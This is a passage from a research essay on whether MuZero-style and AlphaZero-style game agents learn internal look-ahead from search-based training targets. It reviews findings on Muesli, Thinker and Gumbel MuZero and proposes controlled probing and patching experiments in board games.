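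The team then tested the model without MuZero's usual guidance by giving every action the same prior probability and replacing the value network with random play inside the model. This unguided search worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though far less well than the same search with the true rules. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

Once the researchers restored the policy's guidance, enough search with the learned model improved on the raw policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. The policy also helps here by keeping the search among actions whose results the model predicts fairly well.

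A learned model is least accurate on the unlikely moves for which search labels matter most, such as surprising sacrifices. In chess, MuZero's search might therefore train its raw policy less well on sacrifices than AlphaZero's would, even with the same number of simulations. The Go results suggest that this disadvantage can be small in board games.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) found a similar contrast between board games and Atari. They trained a decoder to turn hidden states back into pictures of the game. In 9×9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row), the pictures stayed accurate for a few imagined moves but had blurred by the twentieth. In Atari games, the pictures deteriorated sooner, especially beyond the five steps used in training.

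In Go, averaging predicted values over several steps, as a tree search does, partly cancelled out their errors. This may explain how MuZero plays well with an imperfect model. More search improved play in Go and Gomoku, but thousands of simulations per move made play worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman.

The decoder's errors were part of these agents' training loss, so the agents had to learn hidden states that it could read. The pictures therefore don't show that an ordinary MuZero keeps a readable board in its hidden state. The extra loss had little effect on playing strength. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) similarly reports that such a loss makes the model more accurate but hardly changes MuZero's performance.

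He et al. speculate that the model helps MuZero mainly by giving its policy and value functions a richer representation. Muesli provides some evidence for this.

### Replacing deep search with one step

Muesli's model resembles MuZero's, but Muesli uses it to look only one move ahead. For each action, it adds the predicted reward to the discounted value of the next hidden state, then subtracts the value of the present state to get the advantage. The policy target is

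$$y(a\mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,p(a\mid s)\,\exp\bigl(\mathrm{clip}(\mathrm{adv}(s,a),\,-1,\,1)\bigr)$$

where $p$ is an earlier version of the policy, $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the clip limits the rescaled advantage to between −1 and 1. An ordinary policy-gradient term, based on the rewards from play, completes the policy update.

Because of the clip, these targets can raise an unlikely move's probability much less than visit shares can. A move's odds can grow by a factor of at most $e^2$, or about 7.4, so a move with a probability of 1% can get a target of at most about 7%. In the earlier two-move example, an 800-simulation search gave such a move about 81% of its visits. If look-ahead comes from training on high targets for unlikely moves, Muesli's raw policy should have less of it than MuZero's.

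Muesli and MuZero scored nearly the same on Atari. Their median scores over 57 games were 1,041% and 1,047%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%. With a smaller network, Muesli beat a version that used tree search both to compute its training targets and to choose its actions.

In 9×9 Go, Muesli won about 75% of its games against Pachi, a Go program running 10,000 simulations per move. An agent trained with deep search did better. Adding tree search to the trained Muesli during play closed part of the gap, so some of the other agent's advantage came from searching during the match. The test didn't compare the two agents' policies without search, which is the comparison needed here.

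Hessel and colleagues also trained Muesli's model to predict only one step ahead instead of five. Its Atari scores fell, even though the policy update uses only one-step predictions. The scores fell further when the model no longer had to predict future policies. Learning to predict several steps ahead therefore improves the policy even when no search uses those predictions. This training might add look-ahead to the network's representation, or just more useful facts about the present.

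Finding deep look-ahead in Muesli's raw policy would be strong evidence that deep search targets are unnecessary. It wouldn't rule out any role for search, because information from further ahead can reach the targets over many rounds of one-step look-ahead, as in the value-learning experiments by Boige and colleagues.

### Learning how to use a model

Thinker trains the policy that acts without using search results as targets. Before each real move, the agent takes 19 imaginary steps in its learned model. At each step it chooses an action and decides whether to return to the present state, which it must do after five steps in a row. Only real moves earn reward, but that reward also trains the imaginary choices, so the agent learns to explore sequences of actions that lead to better decisions.

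In Sokoban, this agent solved about 95% of levels after 50 million real moves, while the same learning algorithm with a similar network but no model solved 56.7%. The agent also learned its own search procedure. It tends to abandon an imagined line once it reaches a state it can't undo, such as a box stuck in a corner, whereas a standard tree search returns to the root only after reaching a new position.

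Thinker's designers still supplied much of the search procedure, including the tree, the option to return to its root, and running summaries borrowed from Monte Carlo tree search, such as visit counts and average returns. The agent could learn to plan without the summaries if it had a memory, but it failed when it had neither. Thinker is good evidence that reward can teach an agent to use a model, but weaker evidence that reward alone would produce the whole search procedure.

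Thinker also contains a second policy, the base policy, which supplies suggestions during the imaginary steps. It learns to predict the agent's real moves, so it imitates decisions made after planning. If the base policy looked ahead in its own forward pass, it might have learned to do so by imitating a planner that itself learned from reward.

A more recent agent, RP1, learns how to revise a plan. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) gave it a fixed, already trained model and a learned estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. RP1 starts with a blank sequence of actions, then repeatedly predicts where the sequence leads and uses a network to improve it. The network learns by improving the final plan's predicted outcome, without a search program to imitate.

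On longer trips in a navigation task, RP1 reached its goal 99.3% of the time with 9 predicted sequences per decision. A standard planner using the same estimate reached the goal 73.0% of the time with 9,000 sequences. RP1's designers built in the cycle of predicting, evaluating and revising, so the results show that a network can learn an effective planning step but don't show that it would invent the cycle.

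MCTSnets can't provide evidence of emergent planning, but *Learning to Search with MCTSnets* includes a control that the other studies could use. In this control, the same network had a sham simulator that always returned the current state and no reward. It could do as much computation as the one with a real simulator but got no information about the future, and it solved fewer Sokoban levels. Giving Thinker a sham model would separate the benefit of predictions from the benefit of 19 extra steps of computation.

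### Three places where look-ahead could be

"MuZero looks ahead" could refer to three different parts of the agent:

| Part | What look-ahead there would involve | Active with search off? | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| External search | The program compares sequences of imagined moves | No | Certain, because the designers built it |
| Dynamics function | The state after one imagined move already reflects moves beyond it | No | Decoded states and measured prediction errors, but no test for later moves |
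| Raw policy's forward pass | The encoder and prediction function represent later moves and use them to choose the present one | Yes | Scores only |

In their study of four Sokoban agents, Chung et al. predicted MuZero's moves from the plan its external search had made. Guei et al. and He et al. studied the dynamics function and how the search uses it. None of these studies tested the raw policy the way Jenner et al. tested Leela.

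The dynamics function predicts the result of a given move. By itself, this isn't look-ahead as defined here, because it doesn't involve choosing a move. The model-free DRC has no separate dynamics function, although Bush and colleagues suggest that its memory acts as an implicit model of the board. In that agent, prediction and choice happen in the same layers.

### Testing the raw policy on its own

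To find out whether the raw policy looks ahead, experimenters could switch the search off, run the encoder and prediction function once, and apply the same probes and patches as in Leela. They should do this for agents trained with true rules and with learned ones. Comparing ordinary AlphaZero with ordinary MuZero would mix up the source of the rules with the effect of training on imagined steps, so the experiment needs four arms:

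| | Losses from imagined steps train the encoder | Those losses don't reach the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Search uses the true rules | AlphaZero with an added dynamics function that its search ignores | Ordinary AlphaZero |
| Search uses the learned model | Ordinary MuZero | MuZero with the encoder shielded from those losses |

All four arms would share the same encoder, search budget and value targets. A pilot should check the shielded MuZero first, because its dynamics function might be too inaccurate for a useful search.

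Board games suit this test because MuZero's hidden state keeps the board's layout in these games, so experimenters can patch the hidden state at individual squares. In Atari games, the hidden state is only a 6×6 grid.

Probes could easily mislead in this experiment. MuZero's encoder might store information about later moves only because the dynamics function needs it, and a probe would find this information even if the raw policy did not use it. In Leela, Cruz found that probes could decode the opponent's moves even where patching gave no conclusive evidence that this information affected Leela's choice of move.

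Experimenters should therefore measure how much each patch changes both the raw policy and the predictions made after the dynamics function has simulated one or two moves.

| Result with the search off | What it would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead in all four arms | The raw policy can learn it without true rules or training on imagined steps | Whether it needs search targets, which every arm has |
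| Look-ahead only with true rules | Searches with the learned model don't teach it in this game | Whether a more accurate model would |
| Look-ahead only where imagined steps train the encoder | Visit shares for the present position aren't enough for this network | Whether imagined steps would be enough without search targets |
| Probes succeed, but patches change only the imagined predictions | The encoder stores future information for the dynamics function | Whether the raw policy looks ahead in a form the patches missed |
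| No look-ahead in any arm | Nothing, unless the same tests detect it in a positive control | Whether a larger network or a harder game would produce it |

A negative result would apply only to the raw policy, since the complete agent would still use search to look ahead. Bad moves alone wouldn't count as a negative result, given the forgotten puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues found.

Adding Muesli and a reward-only agent such as KLENT, both with the same encoder, would extend the test to search targets. If all the agents looked ahead equally well at the same playing strength, the case for copied search in that game and network would be weak.

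Much of the software already exists. Guei and colleagues used MiniZero, an open-source framework that can train both AlphaZero and MuZero. But their Go and Gomoku networks had only three residual blocks, while the best-developed plans in Bush and colleagues' Sokoban ResNet took about ten or more blocks to form. An experiment with such shallow networks could miss look-ahead that a deeper network would learn.

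## Varying the amount of search behind the targets

Besides comparing search targets with reward targets, experimenters can vary the amount of search used to produce the search targets. If search targets cause look-ahead, networks that learn from longer or deeper searches should look ahead more, or further, than networks that learn from short ones. If the task itself causes look-ahead, the amount of search should matter much less.

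Several studies have measured how varying the teacher's search affects how well the students play, but no published study appears to have measured how it affects look-ahead inside the students.

### Budget, depth and kind of search

Teacher searches can differ in their budget, their depth (how many moves ahead the tree reaches) and their rule for choosing which positions to examine. Depth normally rises with budget, but slowly. If a search considers about three moves in every position, 8 simulations reach about two moves ahead, 128 reach between four and five, and 800 reach about six. *PokaiTrainer* (2026), which describes a search-based program for competitive Pokémon battles, reports median depths of 2, 3 and 4 for budgets of 8, 16 and 32.

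To change only the depth of the search tree, an experimenter can cap it and keep the number of simulations the same. The simulations that would have gone deeper then improve the estimates of nearby moves.

Researchers can use search separately to compute the training labels, to choose moves in the training games, and to choose moves when they test the agent. Many studies of playing strength leave search on during testing, but a study of look-ahead in the raw policy has to turn it off.

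### Search for labels and search for play

The fullest measurements come from *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, in which Hamrick and colleagues altered MuZero's search on eight tasks. They scaled scores so that an untrained policy gets 0% and full MuZero, which also searches during the test, gets 100%. Their baseline, which searched only one step deep to compute its labels and chose its moves with the raw policy, had a median score of 46.7%. The table gives the scores of three variants that searched deeper during training but used the raw policy during the test.

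| Task | Deep search for labels only | Deep search for play only | Deep search for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 69.4% | 0.0% | 88.1% |
| Minipacman | 67.6% | 104.9% | 96.8% |
| 9×9 Go | 48.8% | 34.5% | 55.5% |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0% | 57.7% | 92.5% |
| Median of all eight tasks | 68.5% | 66.7% | 90.3% |

The median gains over the baseline are nearly additive, at about 22 points for labels from deep search, 20 for play guided by deep search, and 44 for both together. The four conditions resemble the four-arm design for Sokoban, except that the labels in the conditions without deep search still come from one step of a learned model instead of from reward alone.

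In Sokoban, the agent learned nothing useful when deep search was used only to choose moves. This failure probably has more to do with MuZero's one-step update than with the game, because DRC agents solve nearly all levels after learning from reward, without labels from deep search. In Minipacman, by contrast, search helped most by choosing moves, and adding search labels slightly lowered the score. An experimenter who varied the search budget for moves and labels together couldn't tell which had caused a change in look-ahead.

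The searches used for policy labels and for play can have different budgets within one training run. Braun tried giving a random quarter of the moves a 600-visit search, which supplied the policy labels, and the rest a 150-visit search, which served only to continue the game. Braun went back to searching every recorded move fully because the short searches took about 43% of the search effort without producing policy labels. Braun's concern was efficiency, but experimenters studying look-ahead could use the same method to change the label budget while keeping the play budget fixed.

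*AlphaZero-Inspired Game Learning* (2022) tested whether search during self-play generates better training experience, using 0, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 iterations per move. The agents that searched during training did worse than the one that didn't, both when each agent trained for two hours and when each trained on 12,000 games. Search during training helped only when each agent trained on 250,000 games, and then only slightly. One suggested reason is that agents with long searches play too predictably and explore too little. All the agents used 10,000 iterations per move in the tests, so the results don't show how well the raw policies play without search.

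### Two-step trees

Hamrick and colleagues expected deep search to help most in Go and Sokoban. They limited the search tree to a depth of 1, 2, 3 or 5 steps, or left it unlimited, while keeping the number of simulations constant, and tested the raw policy. The depth limit made little difference in most tasks. Even in Sokoban and Go, two-step trees were enough for what they call "reasonable performance".

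If a teacher that looks two steps ahead can train a good Sokoban policy, good play doesn't depend on labels from a deep search. But this result is far from enough to refute the copied-search explanation.

The study measured reward and did not examine what the networks compute. A network trained on two-step searches might use patterns to play as well as a network trained on deep searches that looks ahead. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that many popular test environments, perhaps including Sokoban, don't demand much sophisticated reasoning.

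Depth also still helped in Sokoban and Go, where its rank correlations with score were 0.59 and 0.96. Deeper trees almost always did better in Go, but the correlation doesn't measure how much better. In Minipacman the correlation was −0.88, so deeper trees tended to do worse. The depth cap applied both to the searches that chose the training moves and to those that computed the labels, so these correlations don't separate the two effects.

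As with one-step value learning, the labels from a two-step tree can also reflect events further ahead, because the value network evaluates the positions at the edge of the tree. If the network gives a low value to positions where a box can no longer reach any target, the search will avoid the push that causes this, even if the level wouldn't fail for another 100 steps. A depth cap therefore limits how many steps each search simulates, but its labels can still reflect later events.

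The number of simulations had a much clearer effect than depth. It had a rank correlation with the raw policy's score of 0.87 in Sokoban and at least 0.6 in every task except Go, although very large budgets lowered the scores in many tasks. In most of these tests, the search used the usual selection rule only for its first move and sampled all later moves from the policy. More simulations may therefore help mainly by comparing the available moves more accurately, so if students looked further ahead when trained with larger budgets, that wouldn't necessarily mean they were copying their teacher's depth.

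### Why visit shares fail at small budgets

The smallest search budgets should be the most informative, since a network that had copied its search would show little look-ahead there. But visit shares make poor labels when the search is very short. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three moves. The network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their true values are 0, 0 and 1. With two simulations, the search tries only the two most probable moves, so the visit shares are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Training on these shares would teach the student never to play the best move, which the original policy would have played 20% of the time.

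Danihelka and colleagues fixed this with Gumbel MuZero, which changes how the search samples moves at the root and computes the target from estimated values instead of visit counts. They assign untried moves an estimate of the position's overall value, so the target doesn't penalize those moves for being unexplored. In 9×9 Go, they trained agents with 2, 4, 16, 32 and 200 simulations per move. Ordinary MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with 2. In Ms. Pacman, MuZero failed with 4 or fewer, and Gumbel MuZero again learned with 2.

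A test for look-ahead in the ordinary MuZero agents would probably find none at 16 simulations and might find some at 200. That difference would not be strong support for copied search, because the agents with small search budgets would have learned hardly anything.

Hamrick and colleagues had the same problem in their budget experiments and used a target that reweights the network's policy $p$ by the search's values:

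$$y(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{q_N(a)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $q_N(a)$ is the value of move $a$ after $N$ simulations, $\tau$ is a constant set to 0.1, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The next table applies the formula to the three-move example, using exact values, an exploration constant of 1.5, and Danihelka's treatment of untried moves.

| Simulations | Visit shares | Reweighted policy |
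|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.12, 0.53, 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.22, 0.13, 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.25, 0.13, 0.63 | almost all on the third move |
| 800 | 0.03, 0.02, 0.96 | almost all on the third move |

With two simulations, the reweighted policy already favors the third move, because the first two turned out worse than the position's average. Real value estimates would be noisier. The formula also keeps the same sharpness at every budget, whereas visit shares become more concentrated as the search goes on, even after it has found the right move.

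### Budgets in complete training runs

Researchers who train complete agents with different search budgets usually hold total compute constant, and they disagree about which budget works best. In *Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2019) trained the same network to play NoGo, a variant of Go that forbids captures, with 200, 400 or 800 simulations per move. The 800-simulation version became the strongest, although it produced only a quarter as many games as the 200-simulation version. In contrast, Ota and colleagues tested AlphaZero in 19×19 Go with 4, 16, 64 and 256 simulations and found 16 the most efficient.

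In both comparisons, a larger search budget also meant fewer training positions, so neither isolates the effect of the labels. Lan and colleagues also tested their agents with search running.

The best search budget also changes during training. *MiniZero* (Wu, Guei and colleagues, 2023) describes a schedule that averages 16 simulations over 300 rounds of training but uses 2 for more than half of the rounds and 200 for the last ten. Schedules like this produced stronger agents in 9×9 Go and Othello than a constant budget with the same total. Deep search seems to help more once the network guiding it gives sensible evaluations. A single number therefore describes the amount of search poorly in self-play, where that network keeps changing.

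More search when generating training data may also stop improving the network even when more search during play still helps the agent. In *PokaiTrainer*, doubling the search budget for generating training data did not improve, over two rounds, a series of networks that had stopped getting stronger. Doubling the budget during play improved an earlier network's results by 4.3 percentage points. Two rounds is a short test, but the contrast is a reason not to infer how much a network looks ahead from how much its complete agent gains from search.

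### Three kinds of teacher in Hex

Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Gradient Search*, varied the kind of search and compared the raw networks, which is the comparison a study of look-ahead needs. They trained networks on 9×9 Hex with three teachers. All three chose the first move of each simulation with AlphaZero's selection rule but handled later moves differently:

- Monte Carlo tree search kept a tree and used its statistics to choose every move.
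- Policy gradient search kept no tree. It adjusted a temporary copy of the policy after each simulation, making moves that led to good positions more likely in the next one.
- Plain Monte Carlo search sampled all later moves from the unchanged policy.

Over about two million games, the network that learned from tree search became the strongest, followed by the one that learned from policy gradient search. When the same network guided all three searches, tree search was only about 20 Elo stronger than policy gradient search, which was about 65 Elo stronger than plain search. The gaps between the trained networks grew because each network guided the next searches it learned from. Policy gradient search was also at a disadvantage because the team had tuned its learning rate for a different network.

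This ranking follows the strength of the teachers, so it doesn't show whether the students differ in look-ahead. But these three teachers would suit a test of this well. Plain search assumes both players will continue with their usual moves. If a sacrifice works only because of an improbable second move, plain search will often miss it, while the other two can find that move and then simulate it more often. If the students have copied their teachers' search, the student of plain search should be weakest at looking ahead in these lines.

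Policy gradient search could also show whether the teacher's tree matters. If its student looked ahead as far as an equally strong student of tree search, then students can learn look-ahead without a tree-building teacher. The identical-labels argument implies that a tree can affect the student only through the labels and positions. Hamrick and colleagues also found no detectable effect on scores when they replaced the tree's selection rule beyond the first move, except possibly in Go.

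### When the network catches up with its search

If the network learns look-ahead from the search, an ability should appear in the search before it appears in the network. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, examined this order in an AlphaZero agent for 9×9 Hex. They tested copies of the agent saved at 21 points in training on nine concepts that Hex players learn. One is the bridge, a pair of pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player connects the pieces through the other.

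For each concept, Lovering and colleagues trained linear probes to detect the pattern in the network's activations, and compared them with controls trained on boards with scrambled cells. They also built positions where the agent would win if it used the concept correctly and lose otherwise. The agent with search began to improve on these positions before the probes began to improve, and it began to pass them before the raw policy did. The researchers conclude that the agent first finds the concepts through search and the network learns them later.

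Copied search predicts that order, but any other order would be surprising, because the test positions were close to the end of the game. A search with the exact rules could find many of the wins by trying moves, even with a poor network. The probes also detect patterns in the present position, not future moves. And a network trained on reward might have learned the same concepts at the same time. Lovering and colleagues say they haven't established a causal link between the representations and the agent's behavior.

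Varying the search budget would make the timing more informative. An agent with 800 simulations should pass the tests earlier in training than one with 32. If the concepts also appeared earlier in its network, and a network trained on the same positions with reward targets showed no such shift, the order would be much harder to explain as a coincidence.

### One set of positions with six sets of labels

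In self-play, changing the search budget can also change the number of games, the positions in them and the quality of the guiding network. The cleanest way to isolate the budget's effect is to keep the positions fixed and change only the labels. Sandmann and colleagues recomputed a training search on chosen positions, but they used the labels to study an existing network and didn't train new ones.

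Connect Four would be a good game for this because of its solver, which gives each position's result and distance from the end.

1. Train a guide network on reward alone, for example with KLENT. Leela's network would be unsuitable because it learned from search.
2. Collect a million positions from games between players of different strengths, with equal numbers of wins at each distance from the end.
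3. Run one 800-simulation search from each position, guided by the same network, and save the results after 1, 2, 8, 32, 128 and 800 simulations. The highest budget is the one that Silver and colleagues used to train AlphaZero.
4. Turn each set of results into labels with the reweighting formula. Repeat with visit shares to see how much the choice of target matters.
5. Train new networks from random weights on each set of labels, with the same order of positions and number of updates.
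6. Measure look-ahead with the same probes, patches and changed-rule tests in every student.

The students should have no value output in the main experiment. If they also learned to predict the correct results, that could teach all of them to look ahead, which could hide the effect of the policy labels.

The labels would take 800 million network evaluations, and every student could reuse them. Each search-trained run in the proposed Sokoban experiment needs about 5 billion. If look-ahead rose linearly with the logarithm of the budget, and the total rise from the lowest budget to the highest were one standard deviation of the variation between runs, about 11 runs per budget would detect the trend 80% of the time, or 66 training runs across the six budgets. Comparing only the lowest and highest budgets would take 34 runs, but it wouldn't show how look-ahead changes between them.

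A second version could separate depth from budget. The experimenters would give every unfinished position a value of 0, so the search gets information only when it reaches the end of a game. Capping this teacher's search at three moves would also limit its labels to wins and losses within three moves, unlike the caps in the MuZero experiments.

### Separating search from label quality

Even when the positions are fixed, larger search budgets produce more accurate labels, which in turn produce stronger students. Braun compared searches by the same network and found that a 600-visit search chose the same best move as a 10,000-visit search in only 72.4% of positions. If students trained on longer searches look ahead more, the reason may simply be that their labels were more accurate.

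The solver makes it possible to test this. Suppose half the positions have a win within three moves and half have a more distant one. The labels from 8 simulations might be right in 95% of the near wins and 55% of the distant ones, or 75% overall. The experimenters could then add deliberate errors to the solver's labels in two ways and compare three students:

| Labels | Near wins | Distant wins | Overall |
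|---|---|---|---|
| 8-simulation search | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| Solver, errors matched by distance | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| Solver, errors spread evenly | 75% | 75% | 75% |

If the students in the top two rows look ahead equally well, the accuracy of the labels at each distance explains the effect of the search. If they differ, the search's particular mistakes must also matter. If the student in the bottom row looks further ahead than the others, the distance at which a teacher becomes unreliable helps determine how far its students look.

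The solver's labels should pass through the same reweighting formula, or they would also differ in sharpness. This control removes only the link between accuracy and budget. The labels still involve search, since a solver also has to work out consequences.

Even when two sets of labels are equally accurate, a network may learn more from one than the other. Braun trained a system to predict which positions needed more search and to allocate search accordingly. With about the same average amount of search, its labels were closer to those of a deep search, but the networks trained on them were roughly 60 to 100 Elo weaker than networks trained the ordinary way. Braun tentatively suggests that many of the labels came from very short searches of easy positions and added little to what the network already knew. The experimenters should therefore also report how far each set of labels departs from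 the guide's own policy.

Hex is less convenient for this control because the 9×9 game is only weakly solved, as Anthony and colleagues mention. Researchers know how to win from the start but don't have the result of every position. Smaller Hex boards would work.

### The curve each hypothesis predicts

A graph of the results would show the teacher's search budget on the horizontal axis, from 1 to 800 on a logarithmic scale. The vertical axis would show the furthest of a student's own future moves that affects its present choice, as measured by patching. All the students would play equally well. Students trained on the shortest searches probably can't get much stronger than the guide, so the comparison would use earlier checkpoints of the others to match their strength.

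If search labels are needed, the curve starts near zero, because a reward-trained guide doesn't look ahead and a single simulation adds almost nothing. The curve then rises as the teacher searches deeper. If the teacher can evaluate only finished games, the curve should rise in steps, one for each move added to the depth cap.

If the task is enough to produce lookahead, the guide already looks ahead, and a student can learn to do so by imitating its moves. The curve then starts high and stays roughly level. The experimenters can test the guide for lookahead before they train any students.

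If repeated computation is what matters, the two curves should be nearly flat, high for networks that reuse their layers and low for networks with separate layers.

If the students learn only multi-move patterns, the patching curve may still climb, because longer searches label more tactics correctly. But the students' scores on the changed-rule tests would stay at chance for every search budget.

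Given the MuZero results, the curve could plausibly rise up to 8 or 32 simulations and then level off. In that case, some search in the labels would help networks learn to look ahead, but the hundreds of simulations behind Leela's labels would add little.
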